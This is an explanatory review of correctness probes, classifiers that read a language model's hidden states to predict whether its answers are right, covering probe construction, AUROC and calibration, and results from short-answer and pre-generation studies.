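# Reading correctness from a language model's hidden states, in short answers and in long reasoning

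## What is a correctness probe, and how is it judged?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the model's answer is right. The language model stays unchanged. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and most ways of checking them, such as running tests on a program or looking up a source, take time or money. A probe takes less of both because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. It needs access to those activations, so outside researchers work almost entirely with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

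### Hidden states

A language model predicts how a text continues. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write out the arithmetic, which in outline is:

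new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer of a language model adds to the vector that earlier layers produced at each token's position. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, so a model with 36 layers that processes 200 tokens produces 7,200 hidden states.

After the last layer, a linear map turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores. A probe is a second readout from the same run. For each item, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe's reading of the hidden state with the Yes or No that the model printed.

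### Building a probe

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) propose a refinement of the standard probe in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. They also built a standard probe for comparison, which makes a good worked example. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model and questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia with short answers.

The model first gets a question, with an instruction to answer briefly, and writes a reply. A rule then labels the reply as right or wrong. Here, a reply counts as right if it contains the reference answer.

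How answers are labelled determines what the probe learns. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found that their text-matching rule marked a request for clarification as a wrong answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a worse problem on 600 school mathematics problems. With a limit of 224 tokens per answer, 60.6% of answers were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers from which a result could be extracted were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong in the first set had been cut off by the limit, so a probe trained on those labels would have learned in part to detect long solutions.

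Next, the researchers run the question and answer through the frozen model and save the hidden state at one layer and one token. Mrykhin and Malykh use the second-to-last token, by which point the model has processed the answer.

They then divide the data into three parts, in this case 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 17,944 for testing. All answers to the same question must go in the same part. Many studies sample several answers to each question (Bhandari and colleagues drew 32), and if some of these are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can identify the question and base its prediction on the results for that question in training. Kirin reports that this kind of leak inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

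The probe itself is usually a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. It normally penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise memorise its examples. For Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model whose hidden states have 2,304 numbers, the probe has 2,305 parameters.

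Some researchers replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that no single direction in the hidden state captures, but its results are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe may compute the answer itself from partial clues, in which case its success is weak evidence of what the model had represented. One safeguard is to train the same probe on shuffled labels and see how well it does. Kirin did this for a probe that picks the best of several candidate answers, and got 0.33 to 0.42 where chance was 0.28. The cause was never found, so Kirin compared each real probe with the same probe trained on shuffled labels instead of with chance.

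To choose the layer and token, researchers fit a probe at each candidate position and keep the one that does best on the validation questions. For Qwen3-8B, the median best layer over three datasets was the 25th of 36, and Mrykhin and Malykh generally found the best layer between the middle and the end of the network. Researchers don't use the test questions for this choice, because reporting the best of 36 test scores tends to overstate how well the probe works. They run the chosen probe on the test set once, at the end. The plain probe for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.762.

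### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard measure in this field. It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

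AUROC is more informative than accuracy when errors are rare. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a probe that labels every answer correct is 95% accurate but useless, and its AUROC is 0.5. But AUROC is usually computed over answers to many different questions, so a probe can score well just by detecting which questions are hard.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If we halve every score in the example, the correct answers get 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, and the incorrect ones get 0.3 and 0.1. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the new scores are badly off as probabilities, because they average 0.28 when 60% of the answers are correct.

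A probe is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are right, so about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by sorting answers into bins by score and averaging the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probe's score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both ranking and calibration, and lower is better. In the example, halving the probe's scores raises it from 0.17 to 0.29.

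Real probes can also rank statements well but be poorly calibrated. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes ranked correct medical statements above incorrect ones, yet their ECE averaged 0.341 over 16 test conditions. Platt scaling, a common fix, reduced the average to 0.135. It passes the probe's scores through a second sigmoid with two parameters fitted on labelled examples. Because this preserves the order of the scores, it can't improve a poor ranking and leaves AUROC unchanged, as *Pinocchio* (2026) confirms with 100 labelled examples per model.

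Adding information to a classifier can improve its AUROC while making its ECE worse. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports an example from a related problem, predicting when a model will be sensitive to shortcuts in physics questions. A hidden-state classifier had an AUROC of 0.760 and an ECE of 0.104. Combining it with other features raised the AUROC to 0.772 and the ECE to 0.171. Which classifier is better depends on the use. Picking out the worst tenth of a batch of answers to check requires a good ranking, while accepting every answer scored above 0.9 requires scores that match how often the answers are correct.

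### Three things a probe may predict

The formula leaves open what the label stands for, and studies that all speak of "correctness" or "truth" use at least three different labels.

Some probes predict whether a statement that the model reads but did not write is true, as with the medical statements above. Others predict whether the model's own finished answer is right, as Mrykhin and Malykh's plain probe does on TriviaQA. A third kind predicts whether the model will succeed on a question it has not yet answered. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for instance, the probe reads the last token of a programming task, and the label is whether the model's first attempt passed the tests.

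Most models choose their tokens partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. This complicates predicting success in advance, but not judging a finished answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a success rate for each question, the expected share of correct answers over repeated attempts, and estimates it from 50 samples for the smaller models and five for the largest. If a model's success rate were exactly one half on every question, no probe that reads only the question could predict single attempts better than chance.

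A probe's AUROC depends on which label the probe predicts, even when the text is the same, so the figure means little unless the label is stated. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had models write programs and then judge them with a Yes or No. They trained one probe to predict whether the program passed its tests and another to predict whether the model's verdict was right. These labels differ when, for example, a model correctly rejects a faulty program. On a set of programming contest problems, the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model, was 0.844 for the program and 0.699 for the verdict. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it was 0.793 for the program and 0.829 for the verdict.

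### Self-evaluation and the rival signals

Current work on whether a model can judge its own answers largely starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tried two approaches, using models of up to 52 billion parameters.

In one experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, the model wrote an answer, then saw the question again with its proposed answer and chose between "True" and "False". The probability it gave to "True" is P(True). For the largest models, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general. Showing the model several of its other attempts first helped, though less so for code and mathematics. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores tended to be near 50% and were poorly calibrated. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from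 wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, which is one reason to treat "is this statement true?" and "is my answer right?" as different tasks.

The other approach estimates P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without evaluating a specific answer. The team sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and ten labeled "I don't know". They added a new output to the model and trained it on these labels. On held-out trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. P(IK) also changed with context. For an obscure question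 about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

P(IK) has the same aim as a correctness probe but isn't strictly one, because training changed the entire model along with the new output. Kadavath and colleagues were concerned that the classifier might be learning how hard a question is in general, and that its calibration was often poor on tasks it had not trained on. Both have remained concerns for probes since then.

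P(True) is one of several alternatives to a probe, most of which need no access to hidden states. Token confidence is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, or a summary such as the average. It is computed as the model writes the answer, but it may be low only because the same answer could be worded in many ways. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%". Agreement among samples is how consistently the model gives the same answer when it answers a question several times. This signal assumes that a model able to answer correctly will keep giving the same answer, and it requires generating several full answers per question. An external judge is a second model, or a person, that reads the question and the answer and assesses whether the answer is correct.

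A probe is worth using only if it beats confidence signals from the model's output, and it does not always do so. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), two hidden-state probes were competitive with these signals before recalibration. After Platt scaling, four output signals had expected calibration errors between 0.016 and 0.037 (lower is better), compared with 0.039 for a neural-network probe and 0.072 for a linear one. The linear probe still had the best Brier score.

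### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models trained only to continue text, but the models people use have had further training. Instruction-tuned models are trained to follow requests, and they answer directly or after brief reasoning. Reasoning models are trained, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before answering.

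Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences gave probabilities that were far too extreme. Flattening them all by the same factor, a "temperature" of 2.5, largely repaired the calibration on three tests.

Reasoning models also make it harder to choose which token's hidden state a probe should read. A short answer has few sensible choices, but a chain of thought has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its length varies from one problem to the next. Campos and colleagues tested a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, but made it answer Yes or No immediately, which lowered its accuracy as a judge to some extent. Letting it reason before each verdict would have used about 1,100 tokens per program and changed the position at which they read the hidden state. Their result therefore applies to the model when it answers without reasoning first.

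### The probe as an outside reader

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. Kirin compares a probe to a stethoscope, which lets a doctor hear things the patient may not hear. This distinction matters a great deal for the claim that a model "knows" when it is wrong, but hardly at all to someone who just wants to know which answers to check.

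A hidden state can contain information that doesn't reach the output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe read the last layer in cases where the model had just given the wrong answer. In one setting, the probe identified the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

To find out whether a model relies on what a probe reads, researchers have to intervene. One method that Barez and colleagues describe removes from the hidden state everything that lies along the probe's direction w:

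h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The model then continues from h′ instead of h. If its behaviour changes, the removed information probably mattered, although the operation may also have damaged something else. If its behaviour doesn't change, the information may still matter, because the model may store it elsewhere too.

Conversely, part of the hidden state can control what the model says without predicting whether it is right. Campos and colleagues searched for a six-dimensional subspace of the hidden state that determines the model's verdict on a program, and found one in some layers of gpt-oss-20b. Copying the values in that subspace from one case into another produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time. But when a probe used the same six dimensions to predict whether the verdict was correct, on programs in a language it had not trained on, its AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.58, no better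 than with six dimensions picked at random.

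## What do hidden states reveal about short factual answers?

Researchers first looked for signs of correctness in hidden states using short factual questions and statements, because a name or a number is easy to mark as right or wrong. These early studies date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. The methods are still in use, and later work has mostly refined which hidden state to read and what to compare the result with.

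### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read a model's answers to yes-no questions from its hidden states without giving the probe any correct answers. They wanted a method for cases where people can't supply reliable labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

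For each question, the researchers write two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both through the frozen model and save the hidden state at the last token. From each "Yes" state they subtract the average of all the "Yes" states, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read which word came last. A linear probe then gives p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of:

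loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the min term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85, or "Yes", in the first example. The loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false, so Burns and colleagues reported accuracy under the better of the two labellings.

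The method was right 71.2% of the time across five models and ten datasets. The model's output, corrected for its bias towards one option, was right 67.2% of the time, and a logistic regression trained with labels was right 83.7%. Only some of the datasets tested factual knowledge. Others involved judging whether a review was positive or what topic a text was about.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the output disagree with the hidden states by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. For one model, UnifiedQA, the output's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the hidden states rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the output, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than the wrong answers.

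A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss can't single out truth. Suppose h is 1 when a question has some yes-no property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 when it doesn't. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero. Its loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible, so a probe for animals does as well on this loss as a probe for truth.

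The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many runs of contrast-consistent search instead learned to tell the two random words apart perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

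Labels solve this problem, because a random word doesn't help predict them. But a probe trained with labels can still pick up anything that happens to correlate with truth in its training data.

### Testing on a topic the classifier has not seen

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels and guarded against such accidents by testing on new topics. Their dataset had 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For the first five, they filled in sentences from tables. For example, a true statement gives the atomic number of hydrogen as 1, and the false version uses a number from another row, such as 34. For general science, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

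Azaria and Mitchell's classifier is a small neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Its input is the language model's hidden state at the end of a statement. They trained it on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for every topic. With hidden states from the best layer of each language model, average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for its Llama 2 7B, where chance is 50%. Accuracy with Llama 2 ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, perhaps because its training data contained more text about cities.

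The wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true. The same classifier reached only 54% accuracy when given representations from BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Prompting OPT itself to label the statements, with a few worked examples, also gave 54%.

A sentence's probability was also a poor guide to whether it was true, because probability depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". The classifier scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62.

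Despite the paper's title, none of these statements involved lying, and the model had not written most of them. Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, and accuracy at the best layer fell to 64%. The AUROC was 0.76, so the classifier ranked the sentences better than its accuracy suggests, but it labelled about 70% of them true when just under half were. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value chosen on 30% of the sentences, increased accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4, a stronger model that read only the text, reached 84% but cost far more to run than a probe on a small model.

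The classifier is still a standard baseline. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from a model's training data to its answers, applies it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and picking the one with the highest score.

### Predicting disagreement instead of correctness

Labeling answers as right or wrong requires reference answers, which are expensive to collect for new subjects. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore trained probes to predict how much a model's sampled answers to the same question disagree, which can be measured without reference answers.

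They measured disagreement with semantic entropy, which earlier work at Oxford had introduced. The model answers a question ten times, with some randomness. A separate language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group, for example. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group, the semantic entropy is:

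H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

H is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers, and 2.30 when all ten differ. Kossen and colleagues divided the questions into high and low entropy, choosing the boundary that kept values within each group as close together as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state of a single answer. Sampling is needed only to create the training data, so using the probe takes almost no compute.

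Kossen and colleagues argue that uncertainty should be easier to read from hidden states than correctness, because uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. Their uncertainty probes carried over to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but were less accurate than methods that draw ten samples for every question.

Disagreement among a model's answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 29 out of 30 attempts, the semantic entropy is only 0.15. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would classify that answer as safe.

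### Reading the exact answer token

Azaria and Mitchell read the hidden state at the end of a statement, and Kossen and colleagues read it at the end of either the question or the answer. But models in ordinary use rarely stop after the answer. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and keep going. The hidden state at the last token may then have more to do with the rest of the sentence than with Hartford.

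In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) proposed reading the hidden states at the exact answer tokens, defined as the tokens whose change would alter whether the answer is correct. They let four models answer freely, using a base version (trained only to continue text) and an instruction-tuned version of both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The ten datasets covered trivia, arithmetic, common sense, film reviews and other tasks.

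When a task has a fixed set of answers, simple rules find the answer in the response. For open questions, the procedure first searches the response for the reference answer. If the response doesn't contain it, an instruction-tuned Mistral model reads the question and response and copies out the short answer. The model has up to five attempts to produce an answer that appears word for word in the response. Orgad and colleagues dropped questions where extraction failed, because these failures might have coincided with wrong answers.

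This procedure locates many correct answers by searching and incorrect ones by prompting a model, and this difference could in principle help the probe. It also uses the reference answer, which nobody has when checking a new response. To avoid needing a reference answer, Orgad and colleagues had each model extract the answers from its own responses to 1,000 trivia questions, which succeeded 95% to 99% of the time.

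Orgad and colleagues then trained logistic regressions on different tokens. The table shows the AUROC they obtained on TriviaQA and on arithmetic word problems. For the last column, they used no probe and scored each response by the lowest probability the model gave to any token of the exact answer.

| Dataset and model | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer | Lowest token probability in answer |
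|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA, Mistral base | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral instruction-tuned | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA, Llama base | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA, Llama instruction-tuned | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Arithmetic, Mistral base | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic, Mistral instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic, Llama base | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Arithmetic, Llama instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

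For the instruction-tuned Mistral, reading the hidden state at the exact answer instead of the last token raised the AUROC on all ten datasets, by 0.04 to 0.18 and by 0.10 on average. The gain was less reliable for the base models. For the base Mistral, the AUROC rose by 0.01 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.79 to 0.78 on questions about film casts.

Token confidence also performs closer to the probes than the paper's title suggests. On TriviaQA, the lowest token probability did as well as the best probe for both base models. Much of that performance came from using only the tokens in the exact answer, a restriction that raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.74 for the instruction-tuned Mistral. A fair test of a probe therefore has to measure token confidence on the exact answer too.

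The correctness signal is strong just after the question, weakens as the model writes, peaks at the answer and rises again slightly at the end of the response. Orgad and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all their datasets and models.

### Correct answers that the model rarely gives

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. Because this compares answers to the same question, the probe can't do well just by detecting which questions are hard.

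In one case, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the instruction-tuned Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. The probe gave its highest score to "Blaenavon".

Orgad and colleagues tested the probe on TriviaQA questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but produced the correct one at least once. Picking one of the model's answers at random was right 15% of the time, and picking with the probe was right 53% of the time. On the arithmetic problems, the figures were 20% and 82%. On TriviaQA questions where a correct and an incorrect answer appeared about equally often, the probe chose correctly 78% of the time, against 45% for a random pick.

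On TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly most but not all of the time, the probe was right 89% of the time, compared with 99% for a majority vote. Over all TriviaQA questions, the probe was right more often than the vote for the instruction-tuned Mistral (71% against 67%) but less often for the base version (62% against 65%). Orgad and colleagues present the selection test as a diagnostic, not as a way to improve answers.

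The result suggests that some models' hidden states contain information about the correct answer that is not reflected in how often they give each answer. The amount of this information depends on what counts as knowledge.

### Ranking every answer to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave a definition that can be measured. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible incorrect ones, and some method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge of the answer, according to that method, is:

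K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

K is the AUROC calculated within one question, except that ties count as failures. Because every pair of answers concerns the same question, a method can't raise K by judging how difficult the question is. Different wordings of the correct answer count separately, so a method must recognise "NYC" as well as "New York City" to get a high K. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge perfect when K is 1.

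The same formula works for scores from the model's output and from its hidden states. If a score from the hidden states gives a higher K than any score based on the output probabilities, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The researchers scored two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and its output probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. P(True), the model's own check of each answer, ranked five correctly. A probe ranked all eight correctly, so K was 1 by its scores, but it would have rejected every answer at a cut-off of 0.5 because it scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.47 and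 "Volvo" at 0.08.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represented a musician. Three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave 1,000 sampled answers per question. Another language model graded these answers, and the researchers added the reference answer where it was missing.

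The probe's training data mattered here. Among ordinary answers, most correct ones come from questions the model can answer and most incorrect ones from questions it can't, so a probe trained on them may learn to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on questions for which the model's most likely answer was correct. They paired that answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model for the same question.

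The probe gave a higher average K than any of three output scores for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with 200 answers per question, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%.

P(True) was always the best of the three output scores, and it is much of the reason Llama's gap is small. The measured amount of hidden knowledge therefore depends heavily on which output scores researchers try. The definition requires a comparison with every possible output score, which no experiment can make. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the output scores had no training. However, a better probe might reveal more hidden knowledge, so Gekhman and colleagues treat their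 estimate as a lower bound.

The probe could not have learned the facts from its training examples. No person, book or product in the training questions could help with the test questions. Classifiers that read only the words of the question and answer scored about 50% on a balanced test, which is chance. The probe scored 64% on the same test, so it was still often wrong about individual answers.

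For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions. For 7.2% of questions, the probe did this and the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

These correct answers were very unlikely, so a probe that had only learned to recognise likely answers would not produce this result. Some of the cases could still be luck, especially where the model had produced few distinct wrong answers to rank against the correct one. Ranking the right name first when someone else supplies it is also easier than recalling it.

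Recall also limits how much a probe can improve the answers a user gets. Using the probe to pick the best of 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples wherever the model had failed to produce it would have raised accuracy to 32.0%.

### Which layers carry the signal?

In these studies, the signal is generally strongest in the middle and later layers, but the last layer is often not the best. Burns and colleagues found that middle layers worked better than the last one in two of their models. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results at layer 20 of 32 for OPT and layer 16 of 32 for Llama 2, although layer 28 was best for sentences that OPT had written. They suggest that early layers mainly process low-level features of the text and that the last layer mainly selects the next token.

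More recent results are consistent with this. Gekhman and colleagues found that K generally rose until about layer 11 or 12 of 32, then stayed roughly level, with a slight drop at the end. The layer that typically worked best in Mrykhin and Malykh's tests is also in this upper range of layers.

No single layer is best for every model. But if the upper two thirds of a network's layers are as similar as Gekhman and colleagues found, the exact layer probably matters less than the token. Choosing the wrong token lowered AUROC by 0.10 on average for the instruction-tuned Mistral.

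### Is one direction enough?

Training a linear probe means searching for a single direction in the hidden state that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. This often works when the questions are all of one kind. Orgad and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 on arithmetic with logistic regression. Gekhman and colleagues found that using one linear probe for all four of their question types led to similar conclusions as using a separate probe for each.

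A more flexible classifier might still find something these probes miss. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a neural-network probe was better calibrated than a linear one but did not have a better Brier score. A small network may therefore improve the probabilities in some settings, but so far there is little reason to think short factual answers require one.

Researchers agree much less on whether the same direction works for every kind of question. Burns and colleagues thought it might. When they trained contrast-consistent search on product reviews alone, it averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than when they trained it on each dataset separately. Orgad and colleagues concluded the opposite after finding that probes trained on one task rarely beat token confidence on another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear classifier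 and other probes on reworded statements, and argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. If so, a more flexible probe may not help, because the limit would lie in the hidden states.

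## Can a probe predict success before the model writes anything?

A pre-generation probe reads the hidden state after the question and before the first output token, and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) had the same aim. The prediction takes only one pass over the question, so it saves the most compute for reasoning models, whose outputs are long.

### What the last prompt tokens can contain

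In a chat model, a template adds a few marker tokens after the question to close the user's message and open the model's reply. Some reasoning models have another marker that opens the chain of thought. These tokens are the same for every question, but their hidden states differ between questions because attention has brought in information from the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues choose which of these final tokens to probe, as well as which layer.

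Before the model writes anything, the probe has no answer to check. But the hidden state could encode the question's topic, how familiar the model is with a named person or place, how hard the question looks, or a partly computed answer.

There is good evidence that a model's hidden states encode a problem's difficulty before the model writes anything. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a linear probe on the last prompt token sorted olympiad-style problems into their annotated difficulty levels. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) instead predicted how long a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-4B, would reason about a problem. They averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt and trained linear probes on 497 olympiad problems. The rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.77 to 0.79, both with Qwen's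 own hidden states and with those of three other models. Surface features of the problem explained about half of the variation in the predictions.

Researchers usually probe a single layer. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a probe at every layer and averages the scores. This gave the highest AUROC of the methods compared in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the benchmarks test whether a method can tell if a statement in the prompt is true. Only TruthfulQA tests whether it can predict an error in the answer the model is about to write.

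### Trivia and the limits of a trivia direction

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible. They ran six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia questions and saved the hidden state at the end of each prompt. They then averaged the hidden states for the questions the model got right, did the same for the ones it got wrong, and took the difference:

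w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

score = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

Here m is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means the hidden state lies on the "right" side of the midpoint. The method estimates only the two averages, so it needs little data. About 160 questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540.

The team trained the direction on TriviaQA and tested it on five other question sets. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a text baseline. The baseline was a logistic regression on an embedding of the question, a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models.

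| Test questions | Direction | Text baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

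On TriviaQA, the text baseline beat the direction for five of the six models, and a more flexible text classifier beat the direction for all six. Hidden states therefore weren't needed to predict success on the kind of question used for training, but they helped on new kinds. On questions about cities and notable people, the direction did better than both alternatives for every model.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal of the model's own competence. Much of the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the direction measures how familiar the subject of the question is. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The question about A. A. Milne's birth year also scored very high, although the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. That score seems to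 reflect Milne's fame, since questions about famous people are usually answered correctly.

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt didn't offer that option. These questions had lower scores than questions the model tried to answer and got wrong. The training labels counted "I don't know" as wrong, which would explain low scores, but not why they were lower than for other wrong answers. The direction therefore probably tracks something like confidence. The team didn't test whether changing the hidden states changed the replies, so the link between scores and replies is a correlation.

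The trivia direction was close to useless on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But all six models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had to give a number immediately, with no working, and they got only 11% to 44% right. The test therefore combined a new subject with an unusual way of answering. Directions trained on GSM8K did better than the trivia direction, so the hidden states did contain some information about correctness.

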